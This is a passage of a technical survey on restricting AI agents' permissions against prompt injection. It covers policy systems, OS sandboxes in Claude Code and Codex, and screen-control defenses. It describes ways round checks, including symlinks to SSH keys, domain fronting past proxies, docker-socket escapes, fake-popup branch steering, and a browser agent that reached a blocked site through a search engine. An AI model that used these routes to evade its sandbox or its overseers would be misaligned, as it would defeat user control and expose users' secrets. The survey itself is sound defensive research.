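*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the rules instead. Before the agent has read anything untrusted, the model gets the user's request and the list of tools, and writes rules on tool names and arguments. Ordinary software then checks every call against them. The rules can change during the task, and *Progent* shows why they have to with an example in which a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail on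 Slack, so once the agent has read it, the model proposes adding the tools for that. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model proposes restricting Slack messages to that name.

Progent compares the old and new rules with an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether any call would satisfy one set of conditions but not the other. If the new rules allow nothing that the old ones forbade, Progent adopts them automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval. Planted text may trick the model into proposing a dangerous rule, but it can't widen the agent's permissions without the approver's consent. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results may still lead Progent to relax its limits. The solver check prevents this only if the approver rejects the dangerous changes.

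In Shi and colleagues' own tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. They set the approver to accept every expansion, as a careless user might, so the solver's veto contributed nothing to the reduction. It was mostly due to the model writing sensible rules. With only the initial rules, the rate was 2.5%. That result is some evidence against Mellafe Zuvic's ban on policies from models, at least where the model reads only the user's request. His objection is stronger when the model revises the rules based on text that an attacker may have written.

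*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) derives the rules from permissions that online services already publish. OAuth divides access to a service into scopes, each of which covers certain operations. MiniScope ranks a scope as broader if it covers more tools. It then uses integer programming, a standard optimization method, to find the smallest set of scopes that covers every step of the agent's plan. The user approves the set, and MiniScope checks each call and keeps the user's credentials away from the agent. Language models were less reliable at finding the minimal set. Commercial models found it for 70–83% of requests and open-source models for 20–34%. However, MiniScope doesn't restrict what the agent does within a scope, so an agent with permission to email an accountant can also email a stranger.

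"The smallest set" may also be ambiguous. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, built tasks from groups of related operations in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. About 30% of tasks on Microsoft Graph and 3.2% of those on Google's services had two or more minimal grants, none of which contained another. For instance, to read the details of a project in Google's BigQuery database service, an application can use a scope that covers 286 operations, including writes, or a read-only scope that covers 565 operations across 27 services. Which is smaller depends on whether one worries more about damage or disclosure. Xu notes that MiniScope settles such cases with a cost formula but that it doesn't discuss whether the answer is unique. These rates are for constructed tasks, and nobody has measured how often working agents run into the problem.

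CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, changes the agent itself and separates planning from untrusted data. According to Shi and colleagues, it derives the order of steps and the movement of data from the user's request alone, so untrusted data cannot change the program's steps. For the errand, the plan would be to read each PDF, find the supplier's name, move the file, and send the September bill from Brandt to the accountant. The grey sentence might corrupt a supplier's name, but it couldn't add a step that reads `~/.ssh`. Shi and colleagues say that this approach requires rebuilding the agent and that the rebuilt agent completes fewer tasks. Alice's to-do list would be hard for CaMeL to handle because the steps are in the untrusted data.

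### Tests of AgentCap

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two benchmarks. AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel booking, Slack and office work, supplied 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones, in which the tools return planted instructions. InjecAgent supplied 1,054 attacked cases, and the researchers built 51 clean cases from its 17 user tasks. They wrote a policy for each AgentDojo domain from the tool and task descriptions, and froze it before the runs. They ran each model on the same tasks with and without AgentCap. Utility in the table is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed.

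| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without and with AgentCap | Utility under attack, without and with AgentCap | Loss of utility on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% | 5.9 points |

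The researchers ran each condition once. The drop in attacks is too large to be an accident of a single run, but the losses on clean tasks are much less certain. On AgentDojo's 97 clean tasks, losses of 3.1 and 7.2 points amount to three and seven tasks, and on InjecAgent the losses are about six and three tasks. Another run might give noticeably different losses.

There is also reason to expect higher losses in practice, because the policy writers had the benchmark's task descriptions when they listed the permitted intents and prerequisites. Someone writing a policy for a general-purpose agent doesn't know what users will ask for. The attacks also came from the benchmarks, and nobody tailored them to AgentCap's rules, so the zeros for GPT-5.4 are good evidence about those attacks but weaker evidence about an attacker who has read the policy.

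Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o aimed only to make the model write a certain text, which a check on tool calls doesn't cover. Others used an argument that the policy hadn't marked as protected, or passed a protected value through a field that the policy hadn't labelled as untrusted. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao call the labelling failures gaps in the policy rather than in enforcement. That describes the software fairly, but whoever deploys AgentCap has to write the policy and will suffer from the gaps either way.

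They also ran Progent on the same 949 attacked tasks. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68.04% of clean tasks and 59.64% of attacked ones, compared with 78.35% and 74.88% for AgentCap, and it let more attacks through. They found that Progent's generated rules often allowed only the argument values that the model had foreseen, which blocked legitimate calls. But people wrote AgentCap's policies with the tasks in view, while a model wrote Progent's on the spot. In the Progent paper's own tests, its attack rate was 1.0%, lower than AgentCap's 5.09%, but the setups differed. For instance, Progent's released version leaves out two travel attacks. I wouldn't rank the two systems on these numbers.

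Smaller tests covered AgentCap's parts separately. It rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session, and it blocked all three malicious calls in another scenario. Tokens limited only by lifetime and number of calls did poorly in that scenario, letting eight calls through before reaching the call limit. Each check took a median of under 0.2 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with a model's response time.

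### Tasks whose needs emerge on the way

Suppose the September bill from Brandt refers to a delivery note in another folder, and the accountant will need both. The grants for the task don't cover that folder, because nobody knew about the note when the task began. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that an agent's permissions adjust as its task evolves. Deciding who or what should adjust them is harder, since a planted instruction can also mention another folder.

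Granting every permission at the start avoids interruptions but gives the agent more authority than it needs. *CreepScope* (2026) compares four ways of granting permissions: all of them for the whole session, only those the task needs, each one at its first use, and each one for a single step. The differences show how much of the excess authority comes from permissions the task never needed, from granting permissions too early, and from keeping them after use. The single-step version marks the best possible result, but it can't be used in practice because it relies on the benchmark's answer key.

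A second model can decide on new permissions while seeing as little untrusted text as possible. In *ToolFence* (2026), a judge model receives the user's request and an outline of the missing permission, such as a payment whose recipient must come from the user. It doesn't receive the account number or the other values in the call. This keeps some planted text away from the judge, though the judge can still misread the request.

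Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, suggest putting a price on extra permissions. An agent begins with a small baseline. It can ask for more within an envelope that the owner has set, but it gets each extra permission on a lease, and every minute of the lease uses up part of a budget that refills over time. The agent sees the prices and can return a permission early. The cost per minute is

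$\rho = s \sum_g h_g\, w_g$

where $w_g$ is the power of permission $g$ (1 for reading and 3 for writing, say), $h_g$ rises with repeated requests, and $s$ rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. The main forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something outside. With one of these present, $s$ is 1.5. With two it is 3, and the system refuses the third at any price.

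In a worked example from Parkinson and colleagues, an agent has to fix a failing build in a public code repository. If it requested read and write access for 20 minutes at the start, it would use 240 units of its budget. If it reads first, requests write access only after finding the fault, and returns both permissions when it finishes, it uses 93 units and holds write access for six minutes. In a second example, planted text leads the agent to request access to one private repository after another and then to try to publish their contents. The budget stops it at eight repositories, but the ban on combining those permissions prevents publication. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a budget limits exposure rather than harm, since a secret can leak in seconds.

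Nobody has tested whether prices change what agents do. The examples come from a short simulation with parameters chosen for illustration. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a model might ignore the prices, or save budget and leave the task unfinished. Their guarantees also require every route to go through the program that issues permissions, and a tool with its own stored credentials bypasses that program.

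The forbidden combination can also arise in ordinary work. Parkinson and colleagues keep each of its elements attached to the session even after a permission has ended, because text the agent has read stays in its prompt. On the errand, the scans include text from strangers, the bills are private, and the email leaves the machine. With those labels, the system would refuse to send the accountant the email the user originally requested. The user would have to approve an exception, or a trusted program would have to pass a cleaned copy of the bill to a separate session that had never read the other invoices.

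## Limiting access to files, commands and the network

AgentCap, Progent and similar systems check a tool call before the tool runs. This check is less useful for a shell command, which can start a program that does far more than the command's text shows. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that a policy enforced only at the tool call can leave gaps. The operating system can close many of these gaps, because a program has to go through it to open a file or use the network.

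### One request to open a file

Suppose the harness has a rule against reading anything in `~/.ssh`, and the model follows the grey sentence and calls `read_file` on the private key. The harness compares the path with the rule and refuses the call. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe a harness built around such decisions. It separates the actions a model proposes from those the host program authorizes. They claim no formal safety guarantees for it.

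Now suppose the model writes a script called `sort.py` that opens the key, and asks to run `python3 sort.py`. If the rule exists only in the harness, the request goes like this:

1. The harness checks the text `python3 sort.py`. The text doesn't mention `~/.ssh`, so the command passes.
2. The harness starts a shell, which starts Python. Both run under the user's account.
3. Python calls `open()` on the key file. This call goes directly to the kernel, the core of the operating system.
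4. The kernel confirms that the account may read the file, and Python gets the key.

The harness is not involved in the last two steps. It could scan the script beforehand, but it could miss a path that the script assembles from pieces or code that the script downloads later.

In the other design, the harness restricts the shell's process before the command begins. Python and anything it starts inherit the restriction. When Python calls `open()`, the kernel applies the restriction as well as the account's permissions, and returns an error instead of the file. Anthropic says this boundary "holds regardless of what the model chose to run".

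The kernel has less information about the task than the harness does. It can detect that a process is trying to connect to a mail server, but not whether the message contains the September bill for the accountant or a tax number for a stranger. Checks on individual calls are therefore still useful within the outer limit set by an operating-system sandbox.

### What the operating system can restrict

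| Mechanism | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Separate user account | Files that the account has no permission to open. Firewall rules can also apply to one account. |
| Linux namespaces | What a process can see, such as a private file tree or a network with no outside connection |
| Landlock (Linux) | Access to files under chosen folders, and TCP connections by port number |
| seccomp (Linux) | Which system calls a process can make |
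| Seatbelt (macOS) | Files, network connections and other operations, according to a written profile |
| Container | Everything outside its own file tree and network, though it shares the host's kernel |
| Virtual machine | Everything the host doesn't connect to it. It runs its own kernel. |

Products combine these mechanisms. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex uses Seatbelt on macOS. On Linux it uses seccomp with bubblewrap, a small program that sets up namespaces, and keeps Landlock for compatibility. On Windows, its stronger mode can run commands under dedicated accounts with few rights. Claude Code also uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap. Claude Cowork runs in a full virtual machine, according to an Anthropic account that Willison quotes in *How we contain Claude across products*. A virtual machine takes more memory and setup, but a program that exploits a flaw in the virtual machine's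 kernel still has to get past the layer that separates it from the host.

The mechanisms also complement each other. A seccomp filter can't enforce a rule about `~/.ssh` because it receives only the path's memory address and can't read the text stored there. It is better at blocking whole kinds of operation. Claude Code's optional seccomp filter blocks Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same machine.

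Most of these controls are policies attached to a process or an account. Under Landlock or Seatbelt, a program tries to open a file by its path, and the kernel checks what that process may do. The program has no reference it could pass to another program. Landlock resembles attenuation in one respect, since a process can add restrictions to itself but can never remove them.

Namespaces are closer to capabilities. If a process's file tree doesn't contain `~/.ssh`, the path doesn't resolve, much like a number missing from a C-list. But the process still relies on the account's ambient authority to access files that are in the tree. An open file descriptor is closer still. A trusted program can open one invoice and pass the descriptor to a text extractor, which can then read that invoice even though its Landlock rules forbid it to open any file.

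### A policy for the invoice errand

For the errand, commands need to write to one folder and reach one mail service. In the format that OpenAI documents for Codex (in beta as of July 2026), the rules could look like this:

```toml
default_permissions = "invoices"

[permissions.invoices.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
"~/invoices" = "write"

[permissions.invoices.network]
enabled = true

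[permissions.invoices.network.domains]
"api.mail.example" = "allow"
```

The first file rule blocks access to the whole disk. The next restores access to the system files that common tools need, and the last to the invoices, because a more specific path overrides a broader one. No rule restores access to `~/.ssh`, so `sort.py` gets an error when it tries to read the key. It can still move `scan_014.pdf` into the `Brandt` folder. The domain rule allows connections to the mail service and blocks all other hosts.

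The mail service also requires a token. A proxy outside the sandbox can hold it so that neither the model nor its commands have it. Anthropic documents a version of this for Claude Code, called masking. The sandboxed command gets a placeholder, and when it sends a request to a host the user has listed, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token. The proxy has to decrypt the request to do this, which requires an experimental setting. Without that setting, the placeholder reaches the mail service unchanged and the login fails, but the token stays secret.

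To mask a secret in a file, the user can give Claude Code a pattern that picks it out. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default skips the masking entry and commands can read the real file, though on macOS it normally blocks the whole file instead. Codex's cloud version takes a simpler approach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, secrets are available while the environment is being set up, and Codex removes them before the agent starts.

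A credential proxy prevents theft of the token but not its misuse, because the proxy adds the token to any request for the mail service, including one that emails the stranger. The domain rule doesn't help, since emails to the accountant and the stranger go through the same host. The user could give the proxy a macaroon that only allows emails to the accountant's address, or a check on the tool call could restrict the recipient.

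The policy also has to cover whatever sends the mail. Like Codex, Claude Code leaves MCP servers out of its sandbox. It also leaves out its built-in file tools and the user's hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points). If `send_email` comes from a local MCP server, that server can open `id_ed25519` even if the rules above forbid it. Anthropic suggests running the whole harness in a container or in its separate sandbox program, so that one boundary covers everything.

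The boundary then also contains the harness's own login and a connection to the model's provider. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a development container with its inner sandbox turned off, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

### Rules about command text

A list of permitted or forbidden commands is easier to set up than a sandbox, but the same action can be written in many ways. Claude Code checks for commands that delete the home folder or other critical paths. The check looks inside nested commands and scripts passed to `bash -c`. It also flags `rm -rf "$DIR"/*`, which starts deleting from the root of the disk if `$DIR` is empty. But Anthropic warns that it can miss commands. The check covers only `rm` and `rmdir`, so a Python script that deletes the same files doesn't trigger it.

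A list of permitted commands fails when one of them can run other code. A rule that allows `python3` with any arguments lets the model run any code it has written to a file such as `sort.py`. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic puts the share with rules for any command at 5% and the share with rules for interpreters such as Python at another 43%, but doesn't make clear whether those are shares of all users or only of users with a rule. It treats the interpreter rules as practically equivalent to allowing everything, and Claude Code ignores them in auto mode, where a second model reviews commands.

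The text of a command may not determine which program runs. A variable set in front of a command, as in `FOO=bar npm test`, can change which one runs, so Claude Code doesn't approve such commands automatically just because they are sandboxed. In Claude Code's list of commands that may run outside the sandbox, an entry for `docker *` doesn't match `/usr/local/bin/docker`, although the two may be the same program. This mismatch is harmless because the command stays in the sandbox, but in a list of forbidden commands it would let the program run.

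A matching command can also be unsafe. Anthropic gives the example of `docker compose`, which takes its instructions from a file in the working folder. If the user exempts `docker compose` from the sandbox, Claude can write that file and then run the command with the user's full access.

### Links and changing paths

Suppose the stranger sends a zip archive that contains `scan_015.pdf`, and the agent unpacks it in `invoices`. The file is a symbolic link, an entry that redirects to another path, in this case `../.ssh/id_ed25519`. A check that only compares the text of paths approves the file because its path is inside the folder. The operating system then follows the link and opens the key.

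The harness can look up where a link leads before it decides, as Claude Code does before it automatically approves a write. But if another process replaces an ordinary file with a link after the harness checks the path and before it opens it, the harness opens a file it never checked. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. A kernel sandbox avoids it by applying its rules to the file the path leads to, as part of opening that file.

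Sandbox rules can also go out of date if the harness prepares them from a list of paths. On Linux, Codex turns a pattern such as `**/*.env` into a list of matching files before the sandbox starts, so the rule may not cover a matching file created later. In Claude Code, if a link replaces a protected settings file, the sandbox doesn't protect the link's target until the next command.

Even a permitted write may later have effects outside the sandbox. A command that can edit `.bashrc`, which the shell runs whenever it starts, can add instructions that later run with all the user's rights. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to shell startup files in the working folder, to its own settings, and to Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. Codex keeps `.git` and its own configuration folder read-only. OpenAI also advises caution with scripts and build steps, which are harder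 to list in advance. For instance, the agent could leave an altered `sort.py` among the invoices, and the user might run it again next month.

### Data sent through an allowed host

A network namespace can cut off all connections, and Landlock can restrict ports, but neither can filter by host name. Both products can therefore send sandboxed traffic through a proxy that checks the requested host against a list.

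Data sent to an allowed host can still reach other people. Anthropic warns about allowing broad domains such as `github.com`, where anyone can open an account. A command with access to the site could upload a file to a stranger's repository. The errand's mail service has the same problem, since it can send data to any email address.

A program may also mislead Claude Code's proxy, which by default relies on the host name the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Some hosting networks serve many sites from the same machines and choose between them by a second name inside the encrypted request. A program can give the proxy an allowed name and put a different one inside, a technique known as domain fronting. A proxy that decrypted the traffic could compare the two names, but an email to the stranger would still look like ordinary use of the mail service.

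Connections within the machine also need limits. Docker, which runs containers, accepts requests through a Unix socket. A program that can reach this socket can use it to start a container with access to the host's files. Anthropic treats access to the socket as access to the whole machine.

File limits and network limits depend on each other. A command with unrestricted network access can send out any secret it can read. Network limits are not enough without file limits, because the command can change settings or programs used outside the sandbox and reach the network through them.

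### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

The table shows what shell commands can do by default, according to Anthropic's documentation from autumn 2026 and OpenAI's from June and July 2026. Claude Code's sandbox is off unless the user or an administrator turns it on. The Codex column describes `workspace-write`, the usual mode for local work.

| | Claude Code, sandbox off | Claude Code, sandbox on | Codex |
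|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Anything the account can read | Nearly the whole disk, including credential files | The workspace and, it appears, most of the disk |
| Writable | Anything the account can write | Working folder, a temporary folder, and folders the user adds | Workspace and temporary folders |
| Reachable | Any host | No host until approved | No host |
| Needs approval | Most commands that change something | New hosts, and retries outside the sandbox | Edits outside the workspace, and commands that need the network |

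The entry on what Codex can read is partly an inference. OpenAI's example of a profile that limits reading to the workspace adds a rule to block the rest of the disk, which suggests that the standard profile leaves the rest of the disk readable.

In Claude Code, the permission mode determines who approves the agent's actions. In Manual mode, the user approves most edits, commands and network access. The `acceptEdits` mode lets the agent edit files and run common file commands, such as `mv` and `rm`, in the working folder without asking. Since version 2.1.283, terminal and VS Code sessions normally start in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions. Anthropic notes that file reads and edits within the working folder mostly skip this review.

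Codex sends approval requests to the user by default. For a folder without version control, such as `invoices`, it recommends a read-only mode, in which it asks before editing files or running commands. In `workspace-write` mode, it could sort all the scans without asking.

Neither sandbox's defaults would keep the private key out of the prompt. A sandboxed command could print `id_ed25519`, and the harness would pass the output to the model. The command couldn't send the key to the stranger directly, but the model could put it in a call to a mail tool that runs outside the sandbox. The approval step would have to stop that call. Codex always asks for approval before an MCP call if the tool's own description marks it as destructive, but a mail tool's description might not.

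Users can turn the limits off. In Codex, `--ask-for-approval never` removes the prompts and keeps the sandbox, while `--yolo` removes both. Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode removes nearly all prompts. It doesn't turn off the sandbox, but by default it allows connections to unlisted hosts and lets a command that failed in the sandbox run again outside it, both without a prompt. Separate settings close these two gaps. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode.

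If its sandbox can't work, for example because a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, although a setting makes the program exit instead. Codex refuses to run a command when it can't enforce the selected policy. An organization can also require its users to keep the sandbox on. OpenAI does this for its own use of Codex, and its staff need approval to connect to unfamiliar domains.

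A sandbox can reduce permission prompts because the user no longer has to approve every command run inside it. TrueFoundry, a software vendor, reports that Anthropic's internal testing found an 84% reduction in these prompts with the Claude Code sandbox, which came out in October 2025. This is a second-hand account of a company's test of its own product, and the test measured interruptions rather than harmful commands stopped.

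## Limiting an agent that works through the screen

The agent's clicks usually go to programs that the user opened, which run outside the harness's sandbox with the user's full rights. If the agent emails the September bill through a mail site in the user's browser, the browser makes the connection, and the user is already logged in.

### Why a click is hard to authorize

A `send_email` call has a recipient field, so a rule can compare the recipient with the accountant's address. When the agent uses the mail site instead, it clicks on a field, types an address, picks a file in a dialog, and then clicks at a position such as (912, 655). That last click doesn't specify a recipient, file or effect. It sends the message if the Send button is at that position, but in a narrower window it may land on Discard. On a shop's checkout page, a click at the same coordinates could pay for an order or cancel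 it.

Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *ceLLMate* that a rule letting an agent click only at (246, 1023) makes no sense, because the meaning of that point depends on the website, its current state and the screen resolution. People think of rules in terms of purchases and emails, but a harness that handles only clicks has to apply them to points on a screen. Security researchers call this kind of mismatch a semantic gap.

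Forbidding particular actions doesn't work well either, because different sequences of clicks can have the same result. Meng and colleagues discuss an attack on OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a browser. The user asked it to investigate an issue on GitHub. An attacker had planted instructions in the issue to copy the user's private email address from Hacker News, where the user was logged in, to the attacker's site. Blocking navigation to Hacker News may not prevent this attack. When the researchers tried this kind of restriction with another browser agent, it searched for the blocked site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

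The model chooses where to click from a screenshot, but the screen can change before the click lands. For example, a dialog can open over the Cancel button and receive the click instead. This is the same time-of-check to time-of-use flaw that occurs when another process replaces the file among the invoices with a link.

### Applications, windows, sites, buttons and effects

A limit on screen control can apply to anything from a whole application to a single effect:

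| What the limit applies to | A rule for the errand | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Use the browser but not the terminal | Any action on any site where the user is logged in |
| Window | Use only the window with the mail site | Any action in that window, which can also load another site |
| Web origin | Use only `https://mail.example` | An email to the stranger, or deletion of the whole mailbox |
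| Interface element | Click Send only if the To field contains the accountant's address | A keyboard shortcut that sends the message without a click |
| Resulting effect | Send one message, with the September bill, to the accountant | Mistakes in working out the effect of a click |

Broad limits are the easiest to enforce because operating systems and browsers already keep track of programs and sites. Claude Code's approval step for controlling a terminal through the screen is a limit by application. Browsers keep sites apart by origin, which is the combination of protocol, host name and port. According to Meng and colleagues, Google's Agent Origin Sets feature limits browser agents by origin, giving them either read-only or read-write access. On the errand, this could let the agent read a supplier's site but act only on the mail site. Read-write access to the mail site would still let it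 email the stranger.

### Rules attached to buttons

*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CSAgent, a system that works out which function a click would trigger. In a graphical application, clicking a button runs code called an event handler. During development, a language model reads the application's source code to find the handlers and the identifiers of their buttons. A conventional analysis tool then traces what other code each handler calls. The model uses this information to write rules that developers can review and correct.

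When the agent is running, CSAgent checks a click as follows:

1. The agent proposes a click at a pair of coordinates.
2. CSAgent gets a structured description of the elements on the screen and finds the one at those coordinates.
3. It uses the element's identifiers to look up the function, such as sending an email.
4. It selects the rules for the user's intent, which a separate model extracted from the request at the start of the task.
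5. It compares those rules with current values, such as the recipient the agent entered. If any rule fails, CSAgent asks the user or tells the agent what was wrong.

The user's intent matters because the same button can be safe for one request and dangerous for another. If the user asked to clear out temporary files, one of CSAgent's sample policies allows the agent to delete only old files in temporary folders. If the user asked to delete a particular file, the agent can delete it only if the request mentioned it. CSAgent takes the intent from the user's request, which the stranger can't edit, whereas AgentCap relies on the intent that the agent's own model declares. The sample policy for composing an email requires the user to provide the recipient explicitly, so the agent might have to ask who "my accountant" is.

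Gong and colleagues report that CSAgent stops 99.36% of attacks. This figure is 100% minus the geometric mean of the attack success rates on three benchmarks: 0.11% for agents that use a command line, 1.97% for agents with structured tools, and 1.21% on AndroidWorld, where agents operate a phone's screen. The ordinary mean is about 1.1%, so using the geometric mean makes the result look slightly better, but all three rates are low.

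To build the AndroidWorld attacks, the researchers paired users' requests with actions that didn't match them, then recorded whether CSAgent detected the mismatch. This is a sensible test of the rules, but it doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by planting text that leads the agent to take actions the rules allow. After one round of corrections, CSAgent stopped every attack on AndroidWorld and the command-line benchmark. Those corrections came after the failures, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well CSAgent would stop new attacks.

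CSAgent's reported delay averaged 6.83%, but it was 48.46% on the benchmark with structured tools and less than 5% on each of the others. The extra check is less noticeable on AndroidWorld because the model already spends a lot of time processing screenshots. Task completion fell by 9.33% on average, mostly on the benchmark with structured tools, because CSAgent treated the web and email as untrusted and blocked actions that relied on them. The tests ended a task at the first failed check, but in real use the user could have approved some of the blocked actions.

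CSAgent needs an application's source code to write rules for its buttons, and the source code of many desktop programs isn't public. The tests used open-source Android apps. Gong and colleagues also offer a proof that no unsafe operation runs, but it assumes that the policies are complete, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

### Rules on web requests

On a website, a rule can apply to HTTP requests instead of buttons. The browser must send the site a request to change anything there, and it sends much the same request whether the agent clicks a button or uses a shortcut. ceLLMate, a Chrome extension built by Meng and colleagues, checks these requests as they leave the browser.

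To recognize the requests, ceLLMate needs a file that Meng and colleagues call an agent sitemap, in which the site's developers match requests to named actions. On Amazon, for example, these actions would include `ViewCart` and `PlaceOrder`. The developers or a trusted third party also write policies for the actions, such as a limit on the price of an order. When a user starts a task, a language model reads the task and the list of policies, picks the smallest set the task needs, and fills in values such as a maximum of $50. Once the user confirms the selection, planted text on a web page can't change it.

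Even a price limit is awkward to enforce, because Amazon's order request doesn't include the total. The sitemap has to specify where the total appears on the checkout page, and ceLLMate saves it from there because the page is gone by the time the browser sends the order. If the agent changes a quantity and orders immediately, the saved total may be out of date, so a small program between the agent and the browser slows the actions down. An agent could also get around the $50 limit by placing two orders of $49, which ceLLMate can prevent by counting orders. The price limit relies on a number from the page, although Meng and colleagues say that ceLLMate never relies on the interface to interpret an action. Their claim is true of how it identifies the order request.

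In the main security test of ceLLMate, the researchers assumed that an attacker had full control of the agent. The user's task was to comment on or upvote an issue on GitLab, a site for software projects, so the policies allowed only reading and writing issues. The researchers wrote 12 scripts that directly tried to achieve an attacker's goals, such as deleting a project or adding the attacker's SSH key to the account, and ceLLMate blocked all 12. The scripts didn't have to fool a model first, so the result is good evidence that the enforcement works. But every attack used an action that the policies excluded, and ceLLMate would not have stopped a permitted comment that contained a secret.

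Choosing the policies is less certain than enforcing them. The three models that Meng and colleagues tested chose the right policies in over 94% of tasks in each category. They got both the policies and the values right in 81–97% of the 32 shopping tasks that had values to fill in. In a separate test of 11 page loads, the extension added 7.25% to the total time with 100 sitemap entries and 15% with 300.

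On the errand, a mail site's sitemap could define a `SendMessage` action with the recipient as an argument, and a policy could allow only the accountant's address. This would stop an email to the stranger no matter how the agent tried to send it. But the site has to provide the sitemap, and for requests the sitemap leaves out, ceLLMate falls back on whatever protection existed before. ceLLMate also doesn't check messages sent over WebSockets, the long-lived connections that many sites use for live updates. It doesn't cover desktop programs or local files either, which Meng and colleagues assume the agent can't use.

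### Plans written before the screen appears

CSAgent and ceLLMate check what the agent is about to do. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) instead protects the choice of action, by adapting CaMeL's separation of planning from untrusted data to the screen. A planner model receives the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program before anything on the screen can influence it. A second model looks at the screen and supplies information the program needs, such as where the Send button is. Ordinary software runs the program and carries out the clicks.

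Each part of the plan observes, verifies and then acts. To send the bill, the plan might request a description of the screen and check whether it fits the statement "a login page is visible". The result selects one of the branches the planner has already written. If there is no login page, the plan gets the coordinates of the Compose button and clicks there. Only the model that reads the screen receives the grey sentence, and that model cannot add a step to the plan.

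The planner has to anticipate every screen that might appear, including those that result from cookie banners, closed browsers and missed clicks. Plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for tasks with structured tools in AgentDojo. About half of a plan's steps never ran. Even so, the system used only 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the unprotected agent, because it called the planner once.

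Foerster and colleagues report that the system retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. The figure comes from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop applications. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the screen, the system completed 62 of 109 tasks, and the 109 appear to be the tasks that Claude completed without the protection. A task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With a single attempt, the system completed 31, or 28%. The single-attempt result is the better guide to everyday use, because with five attempts somebody would have to recognize the successful one, and a failed attempt might already have sent an email to the wrong person. On another set of 60 tasks, results varied by only 3.3 percentage points between three models that read the screen, so the planner seems to matter most.

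An attacker can't add a step to the plan, but false information on the screen can still change which steps run. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Many plans include a step that finds and dismisses a cookie popup, so the researchers put a fake popup inside an advertisement. The agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying structure stopped the attack for simple banner ads but not for HTML5 ads, which can contain their own page elements. A check by a second model failed against an ad with small, deliberate changes to its pixels.

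Suppose the errand's plan has a branch for writing to a supplier whose invoice lacks a page. The stranger could design a document that makes the screen model report a missing page, and the agent would write to him. The harm depends on what the agent sends in that branch. CaMeL's original design also had policies on the data that reaches each tool. Foerster and colleagues left them out because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could refer to, and they suggest translating clicks into meaningful actions as future work. ceLLMate could cover part of the gap by blocking the fake popup from taking the agent to a site outside the task.

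### Tickets for one route to an effect

A rule about the Send button achieves little if the agent can open a terminal and send the same email with a command. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, propose a protocol that applies the same policy to an effect however the agent causes it. Whoever deploys the agent first lists the routes to the effect, each running from an entry point, such as a button or a command, to a sink, the component that makes the effect permanent. All the listed routes must pass through the same enforcement point.

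For the email to the accountant, the protocol would work like this:

1. **Translation.** The agent submits the mail form. A program called a normalizer translates this into a standard effect with ten fields, including the operation, the recipient, the purpose and the class of data. It rejects an action if it can't fill in every field.
2. **Preparation.** A broker outside the agent's control compares the effect with the user's grant and with the agent's earlier actions. If the policy allows it, the broker records the current state, such as the version of the bill, and issues a ticket for this effect by this route.
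3. **Commit.** Just before the sink acts, another program translates the action again and compares it with the ticket. It also checks that the state and the history are the same as before and that the grant hasn't expired. If the bill has changed, it refuses.
4. **Receipt.** The sink sends the email and returns a receipt that identifies the ticket and the state before and after. If no valid receipt arrives, the protocol reports the outcome as indeterminate, because the email may have gone out. The agent can't send it again under the same request by getting a new ticket.

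Suppose the agent has a ticket for the Send button but tries to use it with a command-line mail program. That program might have a settings file that copies every message to a second address. The ticket describes the form on the screen, which has no second recipient, so accepting the ticket would authorize an effect that nobody checked. Even if the button and the program are supposed to do the same thing, they use different code to read the input and fill in defaults.

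The protocol therefore refuses the command and cancels the ticket, which stays cancelled even if the agent returns to the screen. The agent can request a new ticket for the command line. The normalizer for that route has to include the defaults, so the second address should appear in the effect, and the broker can reject it. If the effect is the same on both routes, the policy decision is the same, but each route still needs its own ticket.

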